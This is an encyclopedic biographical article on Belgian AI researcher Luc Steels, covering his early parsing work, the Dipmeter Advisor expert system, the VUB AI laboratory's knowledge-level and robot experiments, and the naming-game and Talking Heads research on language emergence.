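# Luc Steels: A Career in Artificial Intelligence, from Brussels to Paris and Barcelona

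## Training in linguistics and AI, and a first industrial system

Luc Steels (born 1952) is a Belgian artificial intelligence researcher who came to the field from the study of languages. From 1980 he worked in Ridgefield, Connecticut, at the research laboratory of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company. *Luc Steels*, his member entry at the scholarly academy Academia Europaea, lists the posts that followed. In 1983 he became professor of computer science and director of the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, where he also chaired the computer science department from 1990 to 1995. In 1996 he founded the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris (Sony CSL Paris) and became its first director. From 2011 he held a research professorship at the Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Barcelona, funded by ICREA, the Catalan Institution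 for Research and Advanced Studies. He is now emeritus at the VUB. The VUB's short biography gives the same main posts, but much of the published information about his early years comes from Steels himself.

### Antwerp and Pisa

Steels began as a student of languages and literature in Antwerp, first at UFSIA and then in one of the first cohorts at UIA, which have since merged into the University of Antwerp. In TU Delft's interview *Luc Steels*, he recalled that there was no computer in sight when he started. But Jacques Noël, who came from Liège and followed developments in America, taught a linguistics course on language processing. He lectured on computational linguistics, the study of language using computer programs, and on AI research at MIT and Stanford, including the work of Terry Winograd. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that carried out typed English instructions about a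 simulated table of toy blocks.

The lectures led Steels to a summer school in computational linguistics that Antonio Zampolli organised in Pisa in 1972. Winograd, Bill Woods, Roger Schank, Martin Kay and Charles Fillmore were there. Fillmore had developed case grammar, which describes a sentence by the roles that people and things play in the event (who acts, on what, with which instrument), not only by subject and object. Steels soon worked on the same subject. *A Bibliography of Publications of Luc Steels* (2017) lists a 1976 paper on a formalism for case systems, probably the one he took to an AI conference in Edinburgh that he mentions in his thesis. The bibliography also lists papers on the formal properties of what he called completion grammars, a manual for a list-processing package in FORTRAN, and the preprints of a workshop in Antwerp that he co-edited in October 1976.

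Steels completed his doctorate in 1977 in the department of Germanic philology, under the Dutch writer and computational linguist Hugo Brandt Corstius. In *Aspects of a Modular Theory of Language*, Steels (1977) complained that linguists of the time built a grammar first and then simply hoped that it matched the knowledge a listener uses. He instead began with a model of how a listener analyses a sentence, and then asked what form a grammar must have to serve that model. He divided the grammar into "modules or specialists", each of which covers one factor in language and the means by which a language signals it. A module for case, for example, would connect the roles in an event with the features of the sentence that mark them.

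Each specialist can become active independently of the others. A parser, the program that works out the structure of a sentence, can therefore use several kinds of knowledge at once, without finishing one level of analysis before starting the next. This is why biographical accounts describe the thesis as a parallel model of parsing. The modules are not specific to understanding or speaking, so the same grammar can serve both. Steels tried the scheme on only two aspects of language, grammatical function and case. He specified the parser in full and wrote the program for it, but only sketched how sentences would be produced, and he called the whole a progress report. He gave few references because he had picked up most of his ideas in conversation and lectures in Pisa, Lugano, Edinburgh and elsewhere, so it is now hard to tell which ideas came from whom.

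Steels (1979) argued in *General Properties of Natural Language Processing Systems*, a paper from Antwerp, that a completely successful language system would have to be an open system, one that stays in contact with its environment, organises itself and keeps adapting. Self-organisation in language became his main subject in the mid-1990s.

### MIT

Steels told TU Delft that in 1977 he "somehow managed to get into MIT" and found himself in the office of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of its AI laboratory. He estimated that perhaps five laboratories in the United States were then doing AI research. Patrick Winston, Gerald Sussman and David Marr worked at the MIT laboratory.

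Accounts differ on who supervised Steels. In the interview he names Minsky and Seymour Papert, the mathematician who had studied neural networks with Minsky and developed the Logo programming language for children. According to other biographical accounts, Minsky and Carl Hewitt supervised the master's degree in computer science that he finished in 1979. Both may be right, since a student's advisers need not be the supervisors of his degree. Hewitt is a plausible supervisor because he had proposed a model of computation in which independent units work by sending each other messages, and Steels's system at MIT used message passing.

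That system was XPRT. *The XPRT Description System* (Steels, 1979) presented it as a language for describing knowledge, together with methods for reasoning with those descriptions. Its basic unit was the frame, an idea of Minsky's. A frame gathers what is known about one concept, including the constraints between its parts. For example, a frame for a sale has places for a buyer, a seller, the goods and the price, and a constraint that the goods pass from the seller to the buyer. Given some of the parts, a program can use the constraints to work out others, a technique called constraint propagation. XPRT could also assume a typical value where it had no information (default reasoning), and it recorded which conclusions depended on which others.

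Steels organised all this as a society of communicating experts. An "expert" is a piece of program with its own knowledge, and the experts reach a solution by exchanging messages. *Reasoning Modeled as a Society of Communicating Experts*, a report by Steels that the bibliography dates to the same year, describes the result as a reasoning system independent of any domain. The design clearly resembles that of his thesis, but the specialists now divided up reasoning in general instead of the grammar of a sentence, and the techniques for making them cooperate came from MIT.

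Steels also gained practical experience as one of the first users of the LISP machine, a computer built to run LISP, the language in which most AI researchers then programmed. He grew used to windows, a mouse and a local network. When he returned to Belgium, a university there proudly showed him a computer that no longer needed punched cards.

### Symbolic AI and the expert system

XPRT belonged to symbolic AI, in which a program holds knowledge as explicit symbols, such as words, logical statements or rules, and reasons by manipulating them. In the interview, Steels contrasts this knowledge-based approach with a data-based one, in which a program draws conclusions from statistical analysis of data, often with neural networks. He acknowledges that the knowledge-based approach requires somebody to find out what people know and write it down.

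The most practical product of that approach is the expert system, a program that solves specialist problems with knowledge taken from human experts, often in the form of if-then rules. The rules are stored in a knowledge base, and a separate inference engine applies them to each case. *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger* (2022), a history by Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum, three former members of the company's research staff, reports that two early expert systems caught the attention of Schlumberger's management: MYCIN, which helped doctors choose a therapy for infections, and Prospector, which evaluated sites for mineral exploration. In 1977 Jerome Wiesner, president of MIT and a member of Schlumberger's board, suggested that the company look into AI.

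The company chose its first application in 1978, at a conference in its Connecticut laboratory. According to Schlumberger's *Artificial Intelligence* (1990), AI researchers met there with the company's specialists in reading measurements from oil wells. They chose the dipmeter, a probe that shows how underground rock layers tilt. Smith and colleagues report that the group also considered machine learning, but had too little data and computing power for it and thought the field immature.

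*The DIPMETER ADVISOR* (Davis, Austin and colleagues, 1981), the first paper on the resulting program, explains why the task suited an expert system. Recognised experts solved the problem routinely, so the developers could learn from them and measure the program against them. The experts had learned the skill through explicit training, which made it more likely that the developers could write it down as steps of inference. The subject had useful rules of thumb but no reliable general method that an ordinary program could have followed. Schlumberger also had a commercial reason, since it was short of people who could do the work.

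### How the Dipmeter Advisor read a well

Engineers lower the dipmeter into a borehole and pull it slowly back up while it measures the rock's electrical conductivity on several sides of the hole. A tilted layer meets one side of the hole higher up than the other, so the same change in conductivity appears at slightly different depths. A computer uses these offsets and the tool's position to estimate how steeply the layer dips and in which compass direction. The log of a single well may be 10,000 feet long.

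The estimates go onto a chart on which depth runs down the page. Each one appears as a "tadpole", whose head sits further to the right the steeper the dip and whose tail points in the direction of the slope. In a sample log that Reid Smith, in *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems* (1984), reproduces, a tadpole at 8,360 feet stands for a layer that dips about 24 degrees to the southeast. Interpreters give colour names to characteristic runs of tadpoles:

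- In a green pattern the steepness and the direction both stay constant. This usually means that large movements of the earth's crust tilted the whole region long after the sediment had settled.
- In a red pattern the dip grows steeper with depth while its direction holds, as happens near faults and in filled-in channels.
- In a blue pattern the dip grows gentler with depth, for instance where water or wind carried the sediment.

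The program uses these patterns to build a geological account of the well. It first checks the log for signs of a faulty tool or bad processing. It then merges green patterns into zones of "structural dip", the tilt of the whole region, which has to be subtracted before the smaller patterns show clearly. Next it looks for faults, where blocks of rock have slid past one another. Faults matter commercially because they can place a porous layer against a non-porous one, forming a trap where oil collects. The program uses other logs, such as one of natural gamma radiation, to distinguish sand from shale. It then infers the environment in which the sediment settled, including the depth of the water, and finally searches for channels, fans and bars, some of which indicate oil-bearing rock.

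Smith divides this sequence into eleven phases. After each phase in which the program does an analysis, the human interpreter can delete or change its conclusions, add new ones, or rerun an earlier phase.

Several of the phases depend on rules. Under one rule that Davis and colleagues print, a fault is a growth fault, one that moved while sediment was still piling up on top of it, if there is a red pattern over the fault that is perpendicular to it and longer than 200 feet. The inference engine compares these conditions with what the program has stored about the well. If they all match, it stores the conclusion for other rules to use. A stored conclusion might place a growth fault between 13,762 and 13,790 feet and give its orientation and the side on which the rock has dropped. Finding and analysing a fault commonly takes four such inferences. The prototype of December 1980 had about 30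 rules, and the version that Smith describes had 90.

### Steels's part in it

In the interview with TU Delft, Steels speaks of "our Dipmeter Advisor project" and says that through it he got to know Edward Feigenbaum and other Stanford researchers who had developed the first expert systems. According to biographical accounts, he also led the group that developed the program and then brought it into industrial use from Schlumberger's engineering centre at Clamart, near Paris.

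Steels was certainly in Ridgefield. The contents list of a 1980 conference, put online by the British AI society AISB (2019), includes a paper on his MIT system and gives Ridgefield as his address. There is much less evidence that he led the group. He is not one of the seven authors cited as Davis and colleagues. Smith and colleagues name Bud Frawley as leader of the small team that began the AI work in 1977 and do not mention Steels, though a twenty-year history might easily leave out someone who stayed for about two years. No title in the bibliography of Steels's publications refers to the dipmeter.

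The dates also show that Steels can hardly have led the program's development from start to finish, or seen it into commercial service. The company had chosen the task two years before he arrived. Smith writes that collecting the expert's knowledge took 12 to 18 months and building the prototype about four more, so much of the collecting must also have happened before he arrived. Smith and colleagues date the first commercial use to 1984, when Steels had been back in Belgium for two years. He may well have led a group for part of the time between his arrival and his return, and his "short stay in Paris learning more about technology transfer" fits an early attempt to hand the program over.

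### What the program could not do

In 1981 the program worked only on logs from the US Gulf Coast, where it had begun to match a newly trained interpreter. It could not yet recognise red and blue patterns, so the user had to mark them on the screen. Schlumberger's researchers later added simple detection. In retrospect, Smith and colleagues judge that this detection mattered as much to performance as the expert's rules, because good reasoning could not make up for patterns missed at the start.

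The reasoning was also a smaller part of the product than the name suggests. By Smith's count, the rules and the inference engine together made up 30 per cent of the code, while the user interface made up 42 per cent. Schlumberger eventually sold the service at 50 cents a foot, and some clients valued it most because it let them scroll through their logs on a screen.

A harder limit was that the rules contained only what Davis and colleagues called "shallow knowledge". The rule about growth faults is correct as a rule of thumb, but it leaves out why it holds. When a fault moves at the surface, the top layers slump into it and bend. New sediment keeps filling the hollow, and each later layer bends less than the one beneath, so the dip increases with depth and the tadpoles form a red pattern. The program contained the pattern and the conclusion but not the process that connects them, so it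 could not check whether its conclusions about neighbouring stretches of rock made sense together. When two rules gave conflicting readings of the same stretch, it sometimes reported both and left the choice to the user.

All the Dipmeter Advisor's rules came from J. A. Gilreath, a Schlumberger interpreter in New Orleans with a great reputation for finding oil. On familiar wells, he did seem to work by such rules. But when Smith and his colleagues later gave interpreters from around the world examples that were completely new to them, the interpreters all began to reason also from models of the geology and geometry. The system had no such models, and Smith thought it could not acquire them without a redesign.

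## The Brussels laboratory, from expert knowledge to robot behaviour

When Steels returned to Belgium in 1982 to set up an AI laboratory at the VUB, he had to import most of what it needed. He told TU Delft that he brought in the first LISP machines in Belgium, which he believes were also the first on the continent, and installed the first local area network and a laser printer from Agfa-Gevaert. The university had no computer science department yet, and its mathematicians were surprised that he wanted computers and rooms to put them in. Those interested in computing followed the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that a programmer should prove a program correct before typing it in.

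Most of the laboratory's money came from outside Belgium. The European research programmes were just starting, and the laboratory's first AI proposal succeeded. Steels recalls that the university did not know how to handle the sums involved. Belgian support was sporadic. A 1986 government scheme, for example, was meant for computer science in general, not AI specifically. The laboratory also built applications for companies such as ACEC in Charleroi, Bell in Antwerp and Barco, partly to pay for staff, computers and even postage. At one point in the 1980s, about 30 people worked at the laboratory.

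### The founding date and the claim to be first

The laboratory gives a later founding date than Steels does. VUB AI Lab's *The AI Lab celebrated its 40th anniversary in royal fashion* puts the founding in December 1983, and the Royal Flemish Academy's member record also gives 1983. Both dates could be right. Steels probably began work in 1982, became a professor in 1983 and had a formally recognised laboratory by the end of that year.

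The Flemish research register gives a third date, which is harder to accept. It lists Steels in the VUB's computer science department from 1 October 1980, but he joined Schlumberger in Connecticut that year, and according to the Academy he co-founded the department only in 1991. The register is not a careful record, since it also lists "associative rings and algebras", a branch of pure mathematics, as one of his fields.

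The anniversary page also calls the laboratory the first of its kind on the European continent. That excludes Edinburgh, where AI research began in the 1960s, but not Marseille. Kowalski (2024), in *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*, recalls that Alain Colmerauer arrived at the university there in 1970. His team created Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. Colmerauer and Roussel (1992), in *The birth of Prolog*, date the preliminary version to the end of 1971 and a more definitive one to the end of 1972. The team's name also identified it as an AI group. Kowalski cites Philippe Roussel's 1972 thesis from Marseille's "Groupe Intelligence Artificielle".

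The claim is wrong by at least eleven years, unless a named university research group does not count as a "laboratory". VUB's *Collaborative Research Institute* uses a narrower wording, crediting Steels with the continent's first *interdisciplinary* AI research team. This is harder to test because almost any AI group of the time drew on several disciplines. A claim to be the first AI laboratory in Belgium would be much safer, since Steels remembers some work on LISP in Liège and on logic programming in Louvain and Leuven, but no other laboratory.

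### Belgian and European associations

Steels also founded an association for the few Belgians who worked on AI, which first met at the VUB in September 1982. The Academy calls him a co-founder, while the VUB names him as the only founder. The association later merged with its Dutch counterpart to form the BNVKI, now the society for AI in the Benelux countries.

Steels was also a founding member of ECCAI, now called EurAI, the umbrella body of Europe's national AI societies. He says his involvement is why it is legally a Belgian organisation. In 1986 he chaired the programme of a large European AI conference in Brighton, which he calls in the interview the first big one in Europe, though it was the seventh in its series.

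From about 1984, the European research programme ESPRIT brought Steels together with Bob Wielinga and Joost Breuker in Amsterdam. Steels and Wielinga started the journal *AI Communications*, and the two groups ran several large projects on the knowledge level, which became the Brussels laboratory's main idea of the decade.

### The knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI in the United States, introduced the term "knowledge level" in 1982. A description at this level covers what a system knows and what it is trying to do, but not how it is programmed. For example, it would describe the Dipmeter Advisor as knowing which patterns of dip accompany a fault and trying to find the faults in a well. The description stays the same whether a programmer stores that knowledge as rules, frames or something else.

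This mattered to builders of expert systems because a list of rules mixes together several kinds of knowledge. One rule may contain a fact about the world, a decision about what to look at next and a guess that usually works, without marking which is which. In *Components of Expertise* (1990), Steels proposed to separate them. He analysed expertise into three components:

- **Tasks** are what the expert has to accomplish. A large task breaks down into smaller ones.
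- **Models** are what the expert knows or works out about the subject. Some are general, such as a description of how a type of machine works. Others describe the case at hand and grow as the expert learns more about it.
- **Methods** are the ways in which the expert uses models to carry out a task, or divides a task into smaller ones.

Other researchers had already built theories around one or another of these components, and Steels tried to combine them. The editor of AI Magazine, which published the article, called it long but important.

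A car that will not start shows the difference. A common rule of thumb is that if the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat. A program that uses this rule recommends a new battery. But the same symptoms can occur when the battery is sound and the clamp that joins it to the main cable is corroded. If the owner fits a new battery and reuses the corroded clamp, the car still will not start, and the program cannot identify the fault because its rule does not include the clamp.

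Suppose the program has a model of the wiring instead. Current flows from the battery through the clamp and the main cable to a junction. One branch feeds the headlights, and the other runs through the ignition switch and a relay to the starter motor. Both branches are weak, so a single fault must lie before the junction, in the battery, the clamp or the cable. The program requests measurements that will distinguish between these three. With the headlights on, a meter reads 12 volts across the battery posts but only 7 volts just past the clamp. The voltage is lost at the clamp, so the clamp needs cleaning.

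The task here, finding the faulty part, breaks down into listing the suspected parts and choosing between them. The models are the wiring diagram and the growing record of this particular car. One method traces weak branches back to the parts they share, and another takes measurements between the suspected parts. The same methods would work on a telephone exchange, given a different diagram. They also work for symptoms that nobody foresaw. If the headlights had been bright, the rule would not have applied, but a mechanic using the model would have ruled out the shared parts and checked the starter's branch.

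Models have drawbacks too. Someone has to write them, and reasoning through them is slower than matching a rule. They can also be incomplete. If water connects two wires, for example, current takes a path that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Steels and his colleagues therefore kept using rules as well. A program could solve a new case with its model and then store the result as a rule for next time, an approach that Walter Van de Velde, a member of the laboratory, published with the American researcher Tom Mitchell in 1986. If the rule later failed, the program could fall back on the model.

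### KRS and Knowledge Technologies

The laboratory wrote its own language, KRS, to build such systems, and Steels presented it in 1984. KRS extended LISP with frames and, like his XPRT system at MIT, recorded which assumptions each conclusion depended on. If the mechanic's meter turned out to be broken, a program in KRS could withdraw everything it had inferred from the readings and keep the rest.

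Pattie Maes, one of Steels's doctoral students, added computational reflection. A reflective program contains a description of itself, which it can inspect and change while it runs. For instance, it can examine how it reached a conclusion or switch to another way of solving a problem. Kris Van Marcke worked on keeping a KRS knowledge base consistent and then headed Knowledge Technologies, the company that the laboratory spun off in 1986 to bring this work to industry and that lasted until 1995.

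According to biographical accounts, the team's systems ran on LISP machines in real operation, helping to design circuits for digital telephones, schedule Belgian trains, monitor a subway and diagnose faults in nuclear power stations. Published work exists on using models to troubleshoot circuits, but the accounts give no source for the railway system and no performance figures for any of the systems.

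### From knowledge to behaviour

Around 1986, while the expert systems were still doing well, Steels started a second line of research. In the interview he dates the change to the end of the decade and explains that whenever he felt an approach was reaching its limits, he looked for another. Visitors to the laboratory would have seen LISP machines in the 1980s and "small robots and lego vehicles driving around" in the 1990s.

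A diagnostic program receives its facts from a person, who has already decided what counts as a dim headlight, and it does not have to respond quickly. A robot has to work from raw sensor readings and act before the situation changes. Rodney Brooks at MIT had argued that robots could do this without a central plan or a detailed internal picture of the world. This approach, which became known as behaviour-based robotics, links sensing directly to action through many simple processes. Steels saw it as a complement to the knowledge-based approach, suited to quick reactions but not to deliberation.

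The other influence was artificial life, a field Chris Langton had helped to establish, which studies living systems by building artificial ones. Its researchers were interested in self-organisation, in which order arises from many local interactions without anyone directing it. Brussels was a good place to learn about this because the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his group studied self-organising chemical systems at the city's French-speaking university. Steels interviewed Prigogine, Langton and others for a television series, *Science at the Edge of Chaos*. In March 1993 he and Brooks held a spring school for builders of animal-like robots in a castle in the Dolomites. MUHAI's *Exhibition about the Impact of Self-Organisation and Chaos Theory on Artificial Intelligence* documents the school with videos.

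### The self-sufficiency experiment

The laboratory's best-known robot experiment began with David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford. He and Steels built on a 1949 experiment in which the British researcher Grey Walter made two electronic "tortoises" that steered towards light, avoided obstacles and recharged themselves in a hutch. In McFarland and Steels's version, the robots also had to compete for energy and work to get it.

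Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (1994) describes the robots as small vehicles made largely of Lego, with a pocket computer, two motors, a rechargeable battery and sensors for light, infrared reflection and touch. The charging station had two disks mounted on poles and carried a blue light. When a robot drove between the disks, rods on its top and bottom touched them and current flowed.

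Boxes elsewhere in the arena held yellow lamps that drew on the same energy supply and drained the station when all were fully on. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly recovered. Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, presented the lamps in 1995 as "parasites" that regrow. The design was meant to make a lone robot run out of energy, so that one robot would have to keep the lamps dim while another charged.

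Six processes controlled each robot, with no programmed instruction to "go and recharge" or "dim the lamps". They ran all the time, and each added to or subtracted from the speeds of the left and right motors. One kept pulling the speed back towards a default, so that the robot moved forward. Two steered it away from obstacles, one by touch and one by infrared. Two turned it towards blue and yellow light, and the last held it still while it charged. In each cycle the computer added up these influences and sent the totals to the motors.

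A robot's attraction to blue light grew as its battery ran down, so it zigzagged towards the charging station. If it hit the side, the touch process made it back off and turn, and the light then drew it in again, until it happened to slide between the disks. The program contains no instruction to park, although the behaviour looks like a parking manoeuvre. As the battery filled, less current flowed, which weakened the influence keeping the robot in place, and the robot drove off.

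The lamps worked on the same principle. When a robot needed energy and the station had little available, its attraction to yellow light increased. It ran into a box, bounced back and ran into it again until the lamp went dark.

In this design Steels departed from Brooks, whose "subsumption" architecture allows one process to block another. In Brussels no process ever switched another off. To avoid an obstacle, the avoidance process only had to influence the robot more strongly than the process that moved it forward. Steels also rejected the common view that a robot needs a mechanism for choosing one action at a time, a subject on which Maes had published in the meantime. One oddity of the method was that a robot touched at the front and back at once did not react, because the two influences cancelled out.

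Steels reported that the complete system worked, and that people who did not know the design thought the robots were cooperating. The paper traces the paths of single robots but does not measure how long they survived or how often they failed. It also reports that the system worked with one robot as well as with two, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that one robot cannot survive alone. The experimenters could adjust how much energy the lamps took, so perhaps the single robot had an easier arena.

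### One robot works, the other roams

Steels describes a later result, which attracted more attention, in an essay for the magazine Cabinet. By then the robots could adjust how hard they worked. A robot that found too little energy at the station pushed the boxes more on its next turn, and one that found plenty pushed them less. Two identical robots soon began taking turns, with roughly equal time for work and charging. But later one robot ended up pushing the boxes twice as long as the other and came close to collapse, while its partner mostly roamed the arena.

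Steels explains this by a feedback loop that starts by chance. Suppose each robot normally makes ten good pushes per turn, but one day the first makes only nine. The second finds less energy than it needs, so it makes eleven pushes on its next turn. The first then finds more than it needs and makes only eight, which leaves the second even shorter of energy. Each adjustment is reasonable for the robot that makes it, but together they widen the gap between the two workloads until the robots reach a new stable pattern in which one does most of the work.

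Steels draws the lesson that great inequality can develop in human societies even when the rules are fair and everyone starts out equal. The robots show that this is possible, but how likely it is depends on the rule for adjusting effort. These robots responded only to the energy they found, and neither could tell how much the other had worked, whereas people often can tell and can object. Steels asks whether letting the robots keep track of each other's work would restore the balance, but he does not report a test. He also does not say in the essay how many times the experiment was run or how often the unequal pattern appeared.

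The arena stayed in use for about ten years. *Discovering the Competitors* (Steels, 1996) describes a robot in a simulated version of the arena that had to generate and test variations of its control processes to discover for itself that it needed to fight the lamps. Andreas Birk led the students who used the physical arena for research on adaptation and learning. Much of the credit for the robots belongs to engineers. Tim Smithers led the development of the Lego-based hardware, Danny Vereertbrugghen did most of the construction for the 1994 experiment, and Peter Stuer was the main designer of its behaviours and of the whole arena.

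### Colleagues and successors

Steels became the first chairman of the VUB's computer science department while this work was under way. The Academy dates his term from 1991 to 1996, while his Academia Europaea entry gives 1990 to 1995.

Some people at the laboratory worked on subjects other than robots. Walter Daelemans, whose doctoral research Steels advised, wrote his 1987 thesis on a computer model of the forms and sounds of Dutch words. He later set up a group in Antwerp that Steels regards as a kind of offshoot of the laboratory. Bernard Manderick worked on genetic algorithms, which solve a problem by repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. These algorithms have since become a standard tool in engineering, though a reviewer of the laboratory's 1992 proposal on the subject wrote that they were useless and would never find an application.

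Manderick later headed the VUB's Computational Modeling Lab with Ann Nowé, a specialist in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. VUB's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* records that their group merged with the one Steels had founded. Manderick and Nowé then directed the combined laboratory. Manderick is now emeritus, and VUB AI Lab's *Researchers & staff* lists Nowé as director. According to Nowé and Manderick's slides of March 2022, the laboratory had 87 researchers, nearly three times the staff Steels remembers from the 1980s.

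## Paris and Barcelona, and the question of how language begins

By 1995 the robots in Brussels could recharge themselves and fight their competitors, but they were still a long way from human intelligence. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, the first part of which he wrote in 1999, Steels (2015) admits that critical observers were right to see little more than "rat intelligence" in the robots.

That summer he was a visiting researcher at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Tokyo, at the invitation of its director, Mario Tokoro. There he came to think that the missing ingredient was language. People might reach their level of intelligence partly because other speakers keep giving them new distinctions to learn. Self-organisation, which he knew from artificial life, might explain how a language arises without a designer.

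Back in Brussels, Steels began experiments at once, but money was running out. European programmes increasingly funded short projects aimed at products, reviewers rejected his proposals, and the laboratory's survival was in doubt. Tokoro secured funds from Sony, and at the end of 1996 Steels set up Sony CSL Paris as an offshoot of the Tokyo laboratory.

Steels later gave TU Delft a more general reason for wanting a base in industry. Universities were under pressure to do application projects, which he thought was bad for both sides. Companies got cheap labour from doctoral students, then complained that the software was not up to industrial standards. He argued that applications belong in companies. But Sony CSL Paris was mainly for basic research, so the shortage of public money, which he described within three years of the move, probably explains the move better.

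### A basic research laboratory inside Sony

Sony's first laboratory for fundamental research in Europe opened in the Latin Quarter in October 1996. Times Higher Education reported that Steels and his team would keep their academic posts. Boland (1997), in *Language, freedom to think and all that jazz*, counted four full-time researchers a year later. Steels told her that short-term goals "cut off the scientific enterprise". He complained that existing AI systems were "frozen", because their builders analysed a language or a body of expertise once and the program then stayed the same.

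By 2004 the laboratory had seven full-time researchers. In *Getting back to basics* (Yoshida and Johnson, 2004), Tokoro said that his priority was to find new fields in which Sony could excel. Steels said that his laboratory's job was to grow and polish apples, not to take them to market. Some results still reached products. Sony's humanoid robot QRIO used the laboratory's method for adding emotion to a synthetic voice, and its robot dog AIBO used "clicker training" software, based on a technique for training real animals.

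François Pachet, who joined in 1997, led the music group. His systems included the Continuator, which improvises with a musician, and Flow Machines, which produced a song in the style of the Beatles. Peter Hanappe led the sustainability group. Sony CSL's *CSL Paris 20th Anniversary Event* mentions climate modelling and urban agriculture in that field.

Steels remained director for most of the laboratory's first two decades. Falling Walls, a science conference in Berlin, still listed him as director in 2013, after he had taken his post in Barcelona. Pachet took over in 2015, according to the biography on his website, *AI researcher, inventor, entrepreneur and musician*. He left for Spotify in 2017, and the physicist Vittorio Loreto then directed the laboratory until 2023, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *Vittorio Loreto*. That August, Sony CSL (2023) announced Hanappe's appointment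 as research director for Paris.

### How a population agrees on a word

A word is useful only if other people already attach the same meaning to it, so it is hard to see how a first vocabulary could form. Steels wanted one to form without a central authority imposing it or every speaker being born with it. His agents cannot see the whole population or read each other's thoughts.

His solution was the language game, a term he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a language game, two agents have a scripted exchange about something in their shared surroundings, and pairs across a population repeat it. Steels proposed the simplest one, the naming game, in 1995. In it, agents come to agree on names for objects.

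The easiest version to follow is a simplification from 2006. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, gives its rules, which for a single object amount to this:

1. Choose two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker utters one of its words for the object, chosen at random. If it has none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer has that word too, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
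4. If not, the game fails. The speaker points to the object, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Suppose four agents, A to D, start without any words. One possible run is:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A has | B has | C has | D has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | wabo (new) | failure | wabo | wabo | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | kili (new) | failure | wabo | wabo | kili | kili |
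| 3 | A to C | wabo | failure | wabo | wabo | kili, wabo | kili |
| 4 | D to B | kili | failure | wabo | wabo, kili | kili, wabo | kili |
| 5 | C to B | kili | success | wabo | kili | kili | kili |
| 6 | B to A | kili | failure | wabo, kili | kili | kili | kili |
| 7 | D to A | kili | success | kili | kili | kili | kili |

After game 4, three agents know each word. In game 5, C happens to pick "kili". If C had picked "wabo", only D would still have had "kili", and the population would probably have settled on "wabo". Neither word is better, but a chance choice gives one a lead, which tends to grow because more agents can pass that word on.

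### Proof and speed

Steels, Baronchelli and three colleagues introduced the simplified game in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, where they also showed that the agents always come to agree. At any point, one agent might speak twice in a row to each of the others, using the same word every time. A hearer who lacks the word learns it the first time. The second time, the game succeeds and the hearer deletes all its other words. With N agents this takes 2(N − 1) games, or six for a population of four. Such a run is unlikely, but its probability never falls below a fixed minimum, so it will eventually happen if the agents keep playing. Once all the agents have only that word, further games change nothing.

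Bart De Vylder, a member of the Brussels group, and Karl Tuyls published a more general proof in 2006. Earlier formal work usually assumed that an agent hears infinitely many words in each interval of time. De Vylder and Tuyls dropped that assumption and showed that their mathematical model of the game still converges on one language.

A guarantee of eventual agreement is of little use if agreement takes too long. Baronchelli reports that the number of games needed grows roughly as N to the power 1.5, where N is the number of agents. A population a hundred times as large therefore needs about a thousand times as many games, or ten times as many per agent.

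A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Early on, about N/2 different words are in circulation, because two agents who meet before either has a word invent one. If each agent has m words on average, the chance that the hearer knows the speaker's word is about 2m/N. A failure usually adds one word to the population's total, and a success removes nearly 2m. Gains and losses balance when 2m × 2m/N is about 1, so the total stops growing when m is about half the square root of N. At that peak, the population holds a number of words proportional to N to the power 1.5. Since a game adds at most two words, it takes a similar number of games to get there. In simulations, the time from the peak to full agreement grows at the same rate.

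Most of that time passes with little visible progress. In a population of 1,000, only about 3 per cent of games are succeeding after the first 10,000 games. Agreement then comes quite suddenly.

These figures assume that any agent can meet any other, the case that Steels, Baronchelli and Loreto analysed in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008). If the agents stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, the number of games needed for agreement grows as the cube of N, because local vocabularies form and the borders between them move slowly. But each agent needs to remember only a few words, however large the population. Agents agree quickly and still remember only a few words in networks where each has a few contacts but short chains of acquaintance link the whole population.

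*A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2020) describes Steels's original game, which is richer than the simplified one. Its agents deal with many objects and give each link between a word and a meaning a score. The speaker uses the word with the highest score. After a success, both agents raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of its competitors. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. They don't delete the losing words, so in game 5 above, B and C would still have understood "wabo" even if they no longer preferred it. The simplified game also rules out words with two meanings. Baronchelli accepts that scores are psychologically more realistic, but finds that a population reaches agreement without them.

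### The Talking Heads

In the naming game the agents already know what the objects are. A robot has only a camera image, so it also has to form the concepts that its words express. The Talking Heads experiment combined the two problems.

Each "head" was a steerable camera with a loudspeaker and a computer, facing a white board with coloured geometric figures. The agents were programs that travelled over the Internet between installations in cities such as Antwerp, Brussels, Paris and Tokyo. Two agents could play only when both were loaded into heads at the same place.

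They played the guessing game, which Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*. Suppose the board shows a red square, a blue triangle and a green circle, and the speaker chooses the square. The speaker looks for a category that fits the square but not the others. It forms categories by halving a scale, such as horizontal position or redness, and halving the parts again where necessary. If no category separates the square from the rest, the speaker makes a new one. It then says the word with the highest score for that category, or invents a word. The hearer guesses which figure the speaker means and points its camera at it. If the guess is wrong, the speaker points to the right figure, and the hearer has to work out what the word might mean.

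That is harder than learning a name, because the word might refer to the square's colour, shape or position, and agents often guessed differently. The word "bozopite" meant "large" to some and "wide" to others, which caused no trouble as long as the large figures were also wide. Tall, narrow figures exposed the difference, and over 250,000 games the agents settled on one of the meanings.

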